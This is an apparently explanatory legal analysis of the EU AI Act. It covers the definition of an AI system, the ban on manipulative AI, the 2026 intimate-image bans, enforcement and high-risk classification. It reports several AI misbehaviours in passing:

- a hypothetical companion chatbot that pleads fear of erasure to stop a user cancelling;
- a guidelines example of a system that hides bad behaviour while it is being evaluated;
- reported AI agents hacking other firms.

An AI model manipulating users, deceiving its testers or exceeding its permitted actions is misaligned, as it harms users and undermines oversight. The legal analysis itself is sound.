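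The Council's version of the definition named two families of techniques, machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches. The final text moved them from the article to recital 12, which helps courts interpret the article but is not binding by itself. Neither version included the statistical approaches listed in the Commission's original proposal.

The 2021 list of techniques failed because it was overinclusive. The usual argument against concrete wording, that technology overtakes it, explains little of this failure. Large language models are a product of deep learning, so the list would have covered ChatGPT and would still cover its successors. The proposal also allowed the Commission to update the list by delegated act. The Council's shorter version shows that the legislature could have narrowed the list and still named techniques.

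The change left ordinary software outside the definition, but it also removed a test that developers could apply by looking up the method used. A precise definition could have covered, for example, every system whose numerical settings a computer has estimated from data, along with a named set of expert systems. The legislature would then have had to decide openly whether simple statistics count as AI, a decision it could avoid by using the word "infers".

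In 2026 the EU legislature again listed technologies, but for a much narrower purpose. The Digital Omnibus added an Annex XIV that sorts AI systems into groups such as expert systems, machine learning on text and generative AI, so that authorities can approve outside assessors for the kinds of system those assessors are competent to check. A final entry is for emerging technologies "not covered by other codes". The Digital Omnibus also amends Article 3 but leaves the definition of an AI system unchanged.

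### What the Commission's guidelines exclude

The European Commission approved the guidelines in draft on 6 February 2025, four days after the definition began to apply, and adopted them formally on 29 July. It declined to give an exhaustive list of AI systems and wrote that each system needs its own assessment. It did, however, describe four groups that fall outside the definition:

- systems that improve or speed up mathematical optimisation, such as a model that approximates the physics of clouds within a conventional weather simulation
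- basic data processing, such as a database filter or a dashboard of sales figures
- classical heuristics, such as a chess program that evaluates positions by fixed rules
- simple prediction, such as forecasting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average

Few people would argue about how to classify the database filter. The chess program is harder to classify because it works by searching through possible moves, and the Commission elsewhere lists "search and optimisation methods" among the techniques that make a system AI.

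The main dispute concerns a paragraph on optimisation that mentions "linear or logistic regression methods", two of the most common tools in statistics. The European Commission writes that these models can infer but do not go beyond "basic data processing", and that one sign of this could be that a system has been used for many years.

*AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025), a statement by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), objects that this contradicts recital 12, under which the capacity to infer "transcends basic data processing by enabling learning, reasoning or modelling". On ICCL's reading, a model that can infer has already gone beyond basic data processing. ICCL also calls the argument from long use bizarre, because the age of a method should be irrelevant.

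Recital 12 gives the Commission a partial answer, since it distinguishes AI from "simpler traditional software systems". But a method's age is a poor guide to whether it is traditional, even if it is natural to consider it. Logistic regression and the first neural networks both date from the middle of the twentieth century, and nobody proposes to exempt neural networks. An age test would also exempt more systems every year as today's methods became established.

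ICCL criticises the exclusion of simple prediction systems on similar grounds. The Commission excludes systems "whose performance can be achieved via a basic statistical learning rule", even if they technically use machine learning. Read literally, this exempts a large neural network that turns out to predict no better than a simple average. A developer could then leave the Act's scope by building a system that works badly, although a safety law should encourage the opposite. The Commission's examples are all trivial forecasts, so it probably did not intend this result. All the passages ICCL criticised in February nevertheless remained in the version adopted in July.

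### A credit score under the three texts

Suppose a bank estimates the probability p that an applicant will fail to repay a loan, using logistic regression:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = −2 + 0.8 × (missed payments) − 0.1 × (years in current job)

An applicant with three missed payments and four years in the same job has z = 0 and therefore a 50% estimated risk of default. For the same applicant with no missed payments, z falls to −2.4 and the risk to about 8%. The bank rejects anyone above 20%. A computer, rather than an employee, set the numbers −2, 0.8 and −0.1 by finding the values that best fitted the bank's records of past loans.

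Under the 2021 list, the score counts as the output of an AI system on two grounds, because logistic regression is both a form of supervised machine learning and a statistical approach. The bank's lawyers could establish this quickly.

The final text probably leads to the same result. The program calculates the score by itself and has the explicit objective of predicting defaults accurately. Above all, a computer derived the model from data, which is how recital 12 describes inference. The bank could reply that a formula with three numbers is "simpler traditional software", but that argument is weaker because, under the recital, AI also includes machine learning approaches that learn from data, with no exception for small models.

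The guidelines make the answer less certain. A bank that wants to stay outside the Act can point to the words "logistic regression" in the paragraph on exclusions. ICCL replies that the paragraph concerns only systems for improving optimisation, which the Commission contrasts with systems that adjust "their decision making models". ICCL therefore considers regression to be within scope when it helps to decide whether a person receives a benefit or a loan. ICCL's reading is better, because the heading and the examples all concern computational efficiency, and the Commission itself gives fraud detection trained on labelled transactions as an example of AI. Even so, the guidelines were meant to help companies classify their software, and companies can now cite them to argue that one of the most widely used methods in finance is excluded.

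Changing the method while keeping the purpose the same shows where the boundaries lie:

| How the bank calculates the score | 2021 list | Final text | Guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network trained on past loans | AI | AI | AI |
| Logistic regression fitted to past loans | AI | Probably AI | Disputed |
| Points that credit officers chose by hand | Arguable | Probably not AI | Probably not AI |
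| The same average default rate for every applicant | AI | Doubtful | Not AI |

If the officers in the third row happened to choose the numbers −2, 0.8 and −0.1, every applicant would receive the same score as under the regression, but the bank would probably be outside the Act. Credit scoring is on the Annex III list, so whether all the high-risk requirements apply or none of them do can depend on the definition.

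Data protection law avoids the problem because its rules on automated decisions depend on how a score is used. EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI* summarises the 2023 judgment in *SCHUFA*, which concerned a credit agency that supplied scores to banks. The Court of Justice held that calculating such a score automatically is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly on" it. The applicant's protection does not depend on whether a computer or a credit officer chose the weights, although it can also be unclear whether a bank draws "strongly" on a score.

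### How the definition does on Schuett's criteria

In *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, later revised to cover the 2021 proposal, Schuett (2019) derives six requirements for legal definitions from EU law, US law and good legislative practice. A definition should be neither overinclusive nor underinclusive. It should be precise, and it should be understandable to non-experts. Applying it should take little effort and only the information that people usually have. It should also be flexible enough to accommodate technical progress.

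Schuett judged existing definitions of AI, including the Commission's proposal, to be highly vague and too broad, and in some cases also too narrow. Schuett rated only their flexibility as satisfactory and considered it debatable whether they were understandable and practicable. Schuett acknowledges that these ratings are subjective. They also apply to the definitions as a group, and some of those definitions refer to human intelligence, so the complaint about vagueness applies less to a definition that lists techniques than to most of the others.

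Article 3(1) came later, but the same criteria can be applied to it. It is still very broad, since it covers game-playing programs, which Schuett gives as an example of systems that need no regulation. This breadth does little harm because the rest of the Act selects the risky uses, but supporters of the 2021 list could have made the same argument. Under that list, a sales forecast in a spreadsheet would have counted as AI with little practical effect. The list would have mattered mainly for simple software in sensitive uses such as lending. Whether that makes it overinclusive depends on whether a person wrongly refused a loan because of a simple formula deserves the same protection as one refused because of a neural network. If so, the final text has a gap, because it probably excludes points systems designed by hand.

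Article 3(1) is clear for neural networks and database filters but unclear for simple statistics and expert systems. It is hard for a layperson to understand because "infers how to generate outputs" is not ordinary language, and practitioners have had trouble with the definition in tests. How easy it is to apply depends on what the person applying it knows. The developer of a scoring tool knows whether a computer estimated its settings, but a bank that bought the tool may not, and a rejected applicant almost certainly does not. The definition's main strength is its flexibility, because it doesn't depend on any particular technology. The 2021 list was more precise and easier to apply, and the Commission could amend it by delegated act, so its one serious disadvantage was its breadth.

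Schuett proposes defining a law's scope by the techniques, applications and capabilities that cause the risks, rather than by the term "AI". The Act partly does this, since Annex III lists applications, but it covers them only when the software is an AI system. Dropping that condition would end the argument about whether logistic regression counts as AI, but it would also turn the Act into a general law on automated decisions, which is broader than the legislature intended.

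### The Court of Justice has not yet interpreted the definition

As of December 2026, there is no known Court of Justice judgment on Article 3(1) or any other provision of the Act. Some of the AI cases before the Court concern other laws. In November, for example, Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, advised the Court on a Hungarian publisher's copyright claim against Google over the chatbot Gemini.

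Two references from the Sofia District Court do concern the Act. Inside Global Tech's *CJEU Receives Questions on the AI Act Relating to Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes the facts of C-806/24, in which a telecoms company sued a customer over unpaid bills. The customer argued that the company's automatic billing fell under Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk AI systems. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025) lists the Bulgarian court's 17 questions, which mainly concern Article 86 and consumer law. None concerns the definition of an AI system. The case may still depend on that definition, because software that only multiplies usage by a tariff follows rules written by people and is probably not AI.

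The other reference, C-245/25, arose from a dispute between two insurers. MLex's *Bulgarian questions on ‘high-risk AI’ reach top EU court* (2026) reports that the case concerns software that simulates a road accident from data an expert enters. The Bulgarian court asks whether "high-risk AI system" includes a program that "generates automated outcomes or uses elements of artificial intelligence" and helps an expert write a report for the court. That wording conflates automation with AI, which Article 3(1) separates by requiring an AI system to infer. Plenty of software produces automated outcomes without inferring anything.

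In *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, Smith (2026) doubts that either case can succeed yet under Article 86. The Bulgarian judges evidently saw the difficulty, because they also ask in C-245/25 whether a court may seek an interpretation of provisions that do not yet apply. Even if the Court of Justice accepts the questions, it could rule without deciding whether the accident simulator is an AI system, because the relevant entry in Annex III covers systems that assist a "judicial authority" and, as EU Law Radar points out, a court-appointed expert is not one.

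## The ban on manipulative AI

Once a company knows that its software is an AI system, it has to check whether Article 5 bans it. Article 5(1)(a), the ban on manipulation and deception, has applied since February 2025 and carries the Act's highest fines, up to 7% of worldwide turnover. It is also one of the Act's vaguest provisions, because almost every condition depends on a word of degree.

### The conditions and the history of their wording

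In the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), the ban breaks down into four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. Someone markets an AI system, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system employs subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. This means that they appreciably impair someone's ability to make an informed decision, and that the person decides differently as a result.
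4. The decision causes significant harm to that person or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The third condition comes from consumer law. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 defines material distortion in nearly the same words, and courts have applied it for almost two decades. The European Audiovisual Observatory points out that EU audiovisual law already prohibits "subliminal" advertising too. Other terms in the ban are new.

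| Wording of Article 5(1)(a) | Earlier use in EU law |
|---|---|
| "subliminal techniques" | Audiovisual advertising |
| "purposefully manipulative" | None |
| "deceptive techniques" | New phrase, though the 2005 directive bans misleading practices |
| "materially distorting the behaviour" | The 2005 directive, for consumers' economic behaviour only |
| "appreciably impairing" an informed decision | The 2005 directive, almost word for word |
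| "significant harm" | None in the 2005 directive, which does not require harm |

Consumer case law is only a partial guide, even to the terms that Article 5 borrows from consumer law, because it concerns what people buy. Article 5 covers any behaviour, including voting and self-harm.

The Commission's 2021 proposal banned only subliminal techniques, and only when used "in order to" distort a person's behaviour. The European Parliament's amendments added manipulative and deceptive techniques, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The final text also covers unintended effects, but it requires the harm to be "significant", which the proposal did not. The legislature thus widened the ban and relied on a new, untested term to keep it from covering ordinary salesmanship.

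### A companion chatbot that asks a user to keep paying

Suppose Marek, recently divorced, pays for a companion app. When he tries to cancel, the chatbot writes that it is frightened of being erased and that he is leaving it as his wife left him. He stays, moves to a €150-a-month plan and spends €3,600 over two years. In the company's own tests, 30 of every 100 users who started to cancel changed their minds after a neutral message, compared with 45 of every 100 after an emotional plea.

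The company easily meets the first condition because it markets the app. The technique is not subliminal, because Marek reads every word. It is probably manipulative, since the European Commission describes manipulative techniques as undermining a person's free choice, typically by exploiting biases or psychological weaknesses. It is also deceptive if the company would not erase anything. If cancelling does delete the chatbot's memory of Marek, the claim is partly true and the case for deception is weaker.

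The objective is clear if employees wrote the plea to retain customers. If the chatbot learned to plead because its training rewarded long subscriptions, the authority can rely on the effect instead.

Material distortion is harder to prove. The tests suggest that 15 in 100 departing users stay because of the plea, but this shows only that the plea changed their decisions. A half-price offer might keep just as many, and nobody would say that it impaired their judgement. The authority would have to show that the plea made it harder for users to weigh the choice. This is easier under the Commission's account of an informed decision, which includes understanding how the AI system may affect one's own behaviour. Few chatbot users understand that, so on a literal reading most of their decisions would be uninformed.

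The outcome may well depend on whether the harm is significant. One extra month is hardly significant, while €3,600 could be significant for someone on a low wage but not for a wealthy person. Recital 29 (reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu) describes significant harms as "sufficiently important adverse impacts" on health or financial interests. This replaces one vague term with another. The article also mentions harm to a "group of persons" without explaining whether small losses add up. If 10,000 users each lose €30, they lose €300,000 together, but no individual has lost much.

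Psychological harm might be a better argument. One of the Commission's examples is a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent and may lead to suicidal behaviour. Marek's case is much milder, so the company could plausibly win on this condition after losing on the others.

A consumer authority would have an easier case because it would not need to prove harm. The 2005 directive also has a blacklist of practices that are always unfair, including telling consumers that the trader's job or livelihood is at risk if they don't buy. A chatbot pleading for its own survival comes close to this, but it is not a trader with a livelihood. The blacklist rule therefore probably doesn't cover it, though the directive's general ban probably would.

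### What the Commission's guidelines settle

In its guidelines, the European Commission resolves the ambiguity of "purposefully". It lists deceptive techniques separately and without that adverb, so deception need not be deliberate. It also accepts that a system can be "purposefully manipulative" without any human intending it, for example because it learned manipulation from its training data, which leaves the adverb with little effect.

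The Commission also exempts systems whose manipulative behaviour is "merely incidental", as long as the provider has taken appropriate preventive measures. A chatbot that makes up facts may fall outside the ban too, especially if the provider has warned users, added safeguards and kept the system out of sensitive fields such as health. These exceptions are sensible, but "incidental" and "appropriate" are also open to interpretation.

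The Commission follows consumer law in interpreting material distortion. An authority can act before the effect occurs, and it normally considers the effect on the average member of the group that the system targets. However, it may consider the effect on a specific individual when the manipulation is highly personalised. A companion chatbot personalises almost everything it writes, so this exception could easily become the normal test. That would make the law less predictable for providers, who can test a message on a sample of users but cannot foresee every individual's reaction.

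The Commission writes that the bans should be interpreted narrowly because violations carry high fines, but some of its examples are surprisingly broad. One is an AI system that recognises when it is being evaluated and suspends its bad behaviour until the test is over. The system deceives its testers, so the distorted decision would presumably be the one to release it. That reading is possible, but few providers would arrive at it from the article alone.

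The line between manipulation and lawful persuasion remains difficult to draw. Under *Recital 29*, common commercial practices that comply with the law, such as ordinary advertising, are not in themselves harmful manipulation, so a provider has to check consumer law first. The meaning of significant financial harm was also still open in May 2026, when the European Commission published its first annual review of the bans, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026). The Commission concluded that the ban may cover AI systems for scams if they cause enough financial harm, and said it would watch how Member States interpret that requirement. On its *Prohibited practices* page, Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, adds no threshold, calls for a case-by-case assessment and refers readers to the guidelines.

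### Subjective terms as loopholes

In *Maximizing Fundamental Rights Protections in the AI Act*, Simon argues on behalf of the Civil Liberties Union for Europe, a campaign group, that vague or subjective terms create loopholes. Companies usually complain that vague bans catch too much. Simon asked the Commission to define thresholds for "materially" and "significant harm" so that authorities could enforce the ban.

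The structure of the article supports this objection, because an authority has to prove every condition and a company can avoid the ban by defeating just one. If the authority has a 70% chance of proving each of the three contested conditions, and these chances are independent, it proves all three in only 34% of cases, which may not be enough to deter a manipulative company with good lawyers.

A threshold for significant harm would help most with financial harm, but companies could keep losses just below it, and a fixed amount would treat rich and poor users alike. The legislature could instead presume that a loss of more than one month's income is significant and let authorities prove that a smaller loss is too. Psychological harm has no comparable unit, and the Commission acknowledges that the severity of such harm is difficult to measure.

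Simon also wants "subliminal" to include any method that influences people's decisions or opinions without their awareness. This would widen the ban without making it clearer, since background music in an online shop might qualify. Simon expected the Commission to close such gaps through delegated acts, but only the legislature can amend Article 5. The Commission can set thresholds only in its guidelines, which are not binding.

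### Could a company defeat a fine because the ban is too vague?

EU law applies a stricter test of clarity to penalties than to ordinary duties. Article 49 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits convicting anyone for conduct that was not an offence at the time. The Court of Justice infers from this that legislation must clearly define offences and their penalties.

An administrative fine can fall under this rule even if the law does not call it criminal. The Court also considers the nature of the offence and the severity of the penalty, and a fine of 7% of turnover that is meant to deter would very probably qualify. The EU legislature acknowledged in the Digital Omnibus that breaches of the bans added in 2026 may lead to "penalties of a criminal nature". The wording of Article 5(1)(a) can also determine which maximum fine applies. An unlabelled deepfake that breaches the transparency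 rules, where fines are capped at 3% of turnover, may also breach the ban on manipulation, where the cap is 7%, but only if the harm is significant.

Competition law is the closest precedent. It allows fines of up to 10% of turnover for conduct such as "abuse" of a dominant position, a term the treaty gives examples of but does not define. In *Evonik Degussa* (2008), a chemicals company argued that the law gave the Commission too much freedom in setting fines. The Court disagreed, holding that the law is clear enough if a company can work out from the text, if necessary with the help of the courts' interpretation, which conduct makes it liable.

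*AC-Treuhand* (2015) concerned the offence itself. A consultancy had organised meetings for a cartel but did not operate in the cartel's market. It argued that nobody could have foreseen that the ban on anticompetitive agreements applied to it. It lost, partly because a professional firm must take special care and obtain legal advice. But the Court also confirmed that an authority may not punish a company under a new interpretation that the company could not reasonably have foreseen at the time.

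A company fined under Article 5(1)(a) could argue that it is in a worse position than either firm. Competition law had decades of judgments explaining its general terms, whereas this ban has none. The term "significant harm" does not come from the 2005 directive, and in May 2026 the Commission was waiting to see how national authorities would interpret it. If a companion app cost its users a few hundred euros each, its provider could reasonably claim that even an expert lawyer would not have known whether that loss was significant.

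The authority would reply that the third condition has a long history in consumer law, that the guidelines have given examples since 2025, and that Article 5 mainly concerns companies that can afford advice. The Court also accepts that its judgments may clarify a law gradually, as it did in the *Rosneft* case on sanctions. The test depends on what the company could foresee about its own conduct, so the provider of a chatbot that encourages suicide can't defend itself by arguing that milder cases are unclear.

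The ban would therefore almost certainly survive a court challenge, but a large fine in a borderline case might not. Authorities can reduce that risk by starting with small fines. In 2003, the Commission fined AC-Treuhand only €1,000 for its part in an earlier cartel because the charge was new. The fines the Court upheld in 2015 totalled €348,000. If authorities take the same approach to AI, the first companies to test the limits of Article 5(1)(a) may pay very little, which is fair to them but does little to deter others.

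### The bans added in 2026

The legislature took a different approach to AI-generated intimate images, adding new bans instead of relying on the existing one. In its May 2026 review, the European Commission had concluded that Article 5(1)(a) does not cover tools that make such images, because they do not manipulate the victims into harmful behaviour. The ban's open wording therefore did not help against a serious new abuse, and the Digital Omnibus had to add two more bans, which took effect on 2 December 2026. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the final text is more detailed than either Parliament's or the Council's position.

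Article 5(1)(ba) covers systems that create or alter "realistic images, videos, audio or similar material" of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of such a person "engaged in sexually explicit activities". It applies unless the person has given "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". Article 5(1)(bb) covers child sexual abuse material as defined in a 2011 directive, except where national law recognises a "without right" defence, for example for criminal investigations. Paragraph 1a then limits liability under both bans:

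- A provider is liable if generating or altering such material is the system's "intended purpose".
- A provider is also liable if this is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that does not require "significant technical modification", and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures and other safeguards". The safeguards must "reliably prevent" the outcome and correct misuse that the provider observes or learns about.
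- A deployer is liable only for using a system "for the purpose of" generating or altering the material.

Under paragraph 1b, editing an existing intimate image does not count as manipulation if the edit neither increases the exposure nor changes the sexual activity. Someone who only brightens such a picture, for example, is not covered.

These bans contain no test of distorted behaviour or significant harm. Recital 12 of the Digital Omnibus lists the body parts that count as intimate and excludes cartoonish depictions. This narrower drafting solves the problem for apps that exist to undress people in photographs, because their providers have no serious doubt about their legal position.

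For general image generators, it mostly shifts the doubt from which content is banned to which safeguards are enough. If users try to make banned images a million times a day and the filters stop 99.9% of the attempts, a thousand images still get through. The article requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" this, which suggests that a thousand is too many. But recital 12 also accepts state-of-the-art measures that "sufficiently reduce" the likelihood, and by that standard 99.9% might be excellent. The state of the art also changes, so filters that are adequate this year may not be next year.

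This is still an improvement. A provider can measure how often its filters fail, compare them with competitors' filters and fix them. It has no comparable way to measure whether a message "appreciably" impaired someone's judgement. Recital 12 also lists measures a provider could adopt, including refusal training (teaching a model to decline certain requests) and output filters. Similar detail would be harder to write for manipulation, because whether a sentence is manipulative can depend on the conversation, whereas a realistic nude image is recognisable in itself.

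### Enforcement so far

As of early December 2026, no authority is known to have found a breach of Article 5 or imposed a fine under it. The Act's general provisions on penalties have applied since August 2025, but according to the European Commission, the rules for enforcing the bans have applied only since 2 August 2026. Many member states were also slow to appoint authorities. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found that in March the Commission's list of national contact points covered only eight of the 27 member states.

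The first enforcement steps under the Act are not known to involve the ban on manipulation. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests to providers of general-purpose models on 24 August. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic. These followed incidents in which the companies' AI agents hacked other firms, and lawyers dispute whether the Act applies (Constantin, 2026, *AI must remain under human direction*).

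There may have been conduct to investigate despite the lack of cases. For its May review, the Commission examined 3,791 reports of AI incidents worldwide from January 2024 to May 2025. Roughly 750 were covered by Article 5 or were similar enough to need a closer look. The Commission could not classify some of these because the reports contained too little information, a problem that better wording in the Act would not solve.

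Authorities can also use laws they know better. In 2025, Italy's data protection authority fined the company behind Replika, a companion chatbot, €5 million under data protection law. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) notes that the Commission has also examined the risks of generative AI under other digital laws, opening a formal investigation in January 2026. A case under these laws may stop a harmful product, but it does not clarify Article 5.

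Even a case under Article 5 might end without anyone interpreting its terms. National authorities can order a company to correct or withdraw a system, generally within 15 working days, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026). A company that complies may never go to court. Where the AI Office is in charge, the Digital Omnibus allows a company to offer commitments, such as removing emotional pleas from its cancellation page. The AI Office can make these commitments binding and close the case without deciding whether the pleas were illegal. It must publish the decision, so other providers would learn which commitments it accepted, but they still would not know how much harm is "significant".

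## Deciding whether a system is high-risk

If Article 5 does not ban an AI system, the company has to find out whether the system is high-risk, because the Act's heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems. Most of the test consists of fairly concrete lists of products and uses. The difficult part is an exception for listed systems that pose no "significant risk of harm".

### The two routes and the exception

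According to the European Commission's *Article 6* page, a system can be high-risk through the product route (Annex I) or the list route (Annex III). The product route requires both a link to a regulated product and an outside assessment of that product. *Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, by datalawgy, gives collision detection as an example of a safety component and music in a connected toy as an example of something that is not.

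The uses listed in Annex III fall into eight areas, such as employment, education and law enforcement, but a system is not high-risk merely because it is used in one of these areas. A tool that monitors what people write online about a company as an employer relates to recruitment, but Annex III does not list it because nobody uses it to choose between applicants.

The exception in Article 6(3), for systems that pose no significant risk of harm, is open on the list route only. Its wording continues "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making", and it applies if the system meets any one of four conditions:

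- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of a human activity that is already complete.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or deviations from them, and is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review.
- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

A system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of these conditions. The Act takes its definition of profiling from data protection law, which defines it as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as health, reliability or performance at work. This definition is a much firmer test than "significant risk", and data protection authorities have applied it since 2018.

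The exception is ambiguous as well as vague. The word "including" suggests that a provider could prove the absence of significant risk without meeting any of the four conditions, for example with statistics showing that its system rarely makes errors. On the other reading, the four conditions are the only grounds for an exception. Paragraph 6 supports this narrower reading. It lets the Commission add conditions when there is evidence of listed systems that pose no significant risk, and this power would have little purpose if the general phrase already exempted those systems.

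### A CV-sorting tool

Suppose a retailer receives 400 applications for ten jobs. It buys a tool that a provider has trained on the retailer's past hiring decisions. The tool gives each CV a score from 0 to 100, and a recruiter reads the CVs in order of score until there are enough people to interview. The provider would go through the test as follows:

1. The tool is an AI system, because a computer derived the scoring model from data.
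2. No ban in Article 5 covers ordinary scoring of work experience and qualifications.
3. The product route does not apply, since recruitment software is not a product under the laws in Annex I.
4. The list route does apply. Point 4(a) of Annex III covers systems intended to analyse and filter job applications and to evaluate candidates.
5. Three of the four conditions for the exception clearly fail. Scoring people is more than a procedural task, and no human assessment exists yet that the tool could improve or check. The provider might still argue that the score only prepares the recruiter's decision.
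6. That argument does not help, because the tool uses personal data to predict how well someone will do a job. This is profiling, so the tool is high-risk.

The provider does not have to decide what "significant" or "materially" means, and could have saved time by checking for profiling before the four conditions. The Act is therefore clear about the best-known kind of recruitment software, despite its vague terms.

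The vague terms matter for tools that handle applications without evaluating the applicants. Suppose another tool sorts CVs by how completely the applicants filled in the form, and recruiters tend to read from the top. The provider's test shows that recruiters invite 12% of the applicants near the top of the list, but only 7% of the same applicants when the order is random. The tool clearly influences decisions, but it is unclear whether it does so "materially", because neither the article nor recital 53, which explains it, contains a figure. The recital equates material influence with an impact on the substance of a decision and thereby on its outcome. This helps to rule out purely cosmetic effects, but does not settle whether a difference of five percentage points is material.

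### How many systems companies cannot classify

The best-known figures on this problem predate the final text of the Act. *Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (appliedAI, 2023) examined 106 systems for ordinary business functions. appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI in industry, took the systems from a public library of examples it had built earlier. Using the drafts of the Commission, Parliament and Council, it assessed whether each system was AI, whether the Act covered it, whether it was banned and whether it was high-risk.

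appliedAI classed 18% of the systems as high-risk and 42% as low-risk, and could not decide about 40%. One further system was possibly banned. The true share of high-risk systems could therefore have been anywhere from 18% to 58%, whereas the Commission had expected 5% to 15%. The results varied greatly between business functions:

| Business function | High-risk | Unclear | Low-risk |
|---|---|---|---|
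| Human resources | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Accounting and finance | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| Customer service | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Production | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Marketing and sales | 0 | 1 | 13 |
| All ten functions | 19 | 42 | 44 |

Human resources had the most high-risk systems but almost no unclear ones, because the drafts listed recruitment and worker management as high-risk uses. The unclear cases mostly involved terms that needed further definition. For example, appliedAI could not tell whether a bank that screens payments for money laundering, as the law requires, is acting "on behalf of" a law enforcement authority. It also did not know which assets count as critical infrastructure, or whether a part is a safety component if a backup would prevent harm when the part fails.

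appliedAI expected companies to treat doubtful systems as high-risk and to invest less in them. It had already heard from vendors that customers avoided AI that might fall into this class. However, it also reported that in discussions with the European institutions most of the unclear cases seemed likely to end up as low-risk. The 40% therefore measures how many systems one group of informed readers could not place, which is not the same as the number that a court would find difficult.

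In a later study of German start-ups, appliedAI could not conclusively classify 69 of 628 use cases, or 11%. The difference from the earlier study is too large to be chance, but it does not by itself show that the final Act is much clearer than the drafts, because several things besides the text of the law changed between the two studies.

The mix of systems matters most. In the 2023 study, only 7% of marketing tools were unclear, compared with 45% of all other systems. If nine in ten systems had been marketing tools, the overall unclear share would have been 0.9 × 7% + 0.1 × 45%, or about 11%, even with the same law and the same judgements. A real sample is unlikely to be so lopsided, but a smaller shift towards marketing tools could explain part of the fall.

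However clear the law is, readers also need to know exactly what a system is for before they can classify it. The 2023 entries were short descriptions from public sources, while start-ups' products may have had a more definite purpose. By the time of the later study, appliedAI also had more practice, and there was more commentary on the Act. To isolate the effect of the wording, the same people would have to classify the same fully described systems under both texts, preferably without knowing which text came later.

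### Practitioners classifying their own systems

Both appliedAI studies relied on specialists. *Self-Service or Not?* (Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, 2025) instead observed 78 people who build or manage AI systems for a living, all at one company with more than 100,000 employees. They used a web tool that turned the Act's classification rules into a series of questions, with definitions, examples, links to the legal text and an expert's contact details. Two lawyers had checked the questions.

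In the first phase, 11 practitioners shared their screens while they classified a system from their own work, with at least two researchers present. One system looked for fights in video from train carriages, another controlled heating and ventilation in buildings, and a third highlighted clauses in contracts. In the second phase, 67 people used the tool alone while it recorded their clicks, and then filled in a questionnaire.

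The first group had trouble with the definition of an AI system and with the term "safety component", partly because the Act and the EU's machinery law define the latter differently. An engineer who knows the machinery definition can therefore misclassify a system without noticing. Several participants also misread the questions about banned practices, considering how someone might misuse their system rather than what it was for.

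Participants had the most difficulty with the question about the product route. To answer it, a practitioner has to know whether any of 20 EU product laws covers the system and whether that law requires an outside assessment. In the second phase, 21 of the 67 participants reported difficulty with particular questions, and nine of those 21 named this one.

This is mostly a problem of complexity rather than vagueness. Whether a product law requires an outside assessment usually has a definite answer, but the answer is in that law, which the engineer has never read. More exact wording in the AI Act would not help much, but a good index of the product laws would.

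The study provides much weaker evidence about the exception in Article 6(3). The tool presented the four conditions as a checklist, so nobody had to judge separately whether a risk was "significant". In addition, most systems in the first phase were industrial, which makes the product route more relevant and the list of sensitive uses less so. A sample of recruiters or benefit officers might have complained about different terms.

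Definitions and examples helped most, and participants opened them more often than any other material. Participants rated the availability of an expert very highly in the questionnaire, but only 9% clicked on the expert's contact details. People were more confident when they could say exactly what their system did and who would use it. Those with unfinished or very versatile systems struggled.

Even with this help, only half of the respondents from the first phase felt confident enough to classify a system on their own. Schnitzer and colleagues measured how people worked and how they felt about it, not how often they classified systems correctly. They collected their data before the Commission published any guidelines on the Act, so later users may do better.

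An earlier experiment, reported in *Tough Decisions?* (2023), did measure accuracy. Hanif and colleagues at Delft University of Technology turned a draft of the Act into a decision tree and tested whether it helped people classify cases. It helped people without legal training most, making them considerably more accurate and also faster. Schnitzer and colleagues see this as early evidence that non-lawyers can classify systems themselves, but note that the draft differed from the final law.

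A decision tree can put questions in the right order and keep people from forgetting one, but it cannot define a vague term. Two users who disagree about whether a task is "narrow" will confidently reach different results with the same tree. Testing how accurately people classify systems with a tree also requires an answer key, which in borderline cases is only its author's interpretation.

### The Commission's draft guidelines

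The Commission missed the 2 February 2026 deadline for its guidelines on Article 6. Its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) appeared on 19 May. *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, a briefing by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, attributes the delay partly to national authorities that were struggling to appoint enforcers.

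The draft adopts the narrower reading of the ambiguous exception. In the European Commission's view, the four conditions are exhaustive, and regulators do not separately assess whether a system poses a significant risk. A provider therefore cannot avoid the high-risk class by showing that its system's error rate is tiny. This reading also removes the need to compare a benefits system that makes rare but ruinous errors with one that makes frequent small ones, because both evaluate claims and neither meets a condition.

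This makes the law more predictable by setting aside its vaguest phrase, but the conditions contain vague terms of their own. The Commission interprets them as follows:

- A procedural task is narrow if the system sorts, converts or labels data without judging it. Filing school applications by grade level qualifies, while marking documents as "useful" or "less useful" does not.
- An improvement may refine what a person has done but must not produce a materially different result.
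- A system that compares decisions with earlier ones may point out discrepancies. It must not propose a new decision, and the human review must be meaningful.
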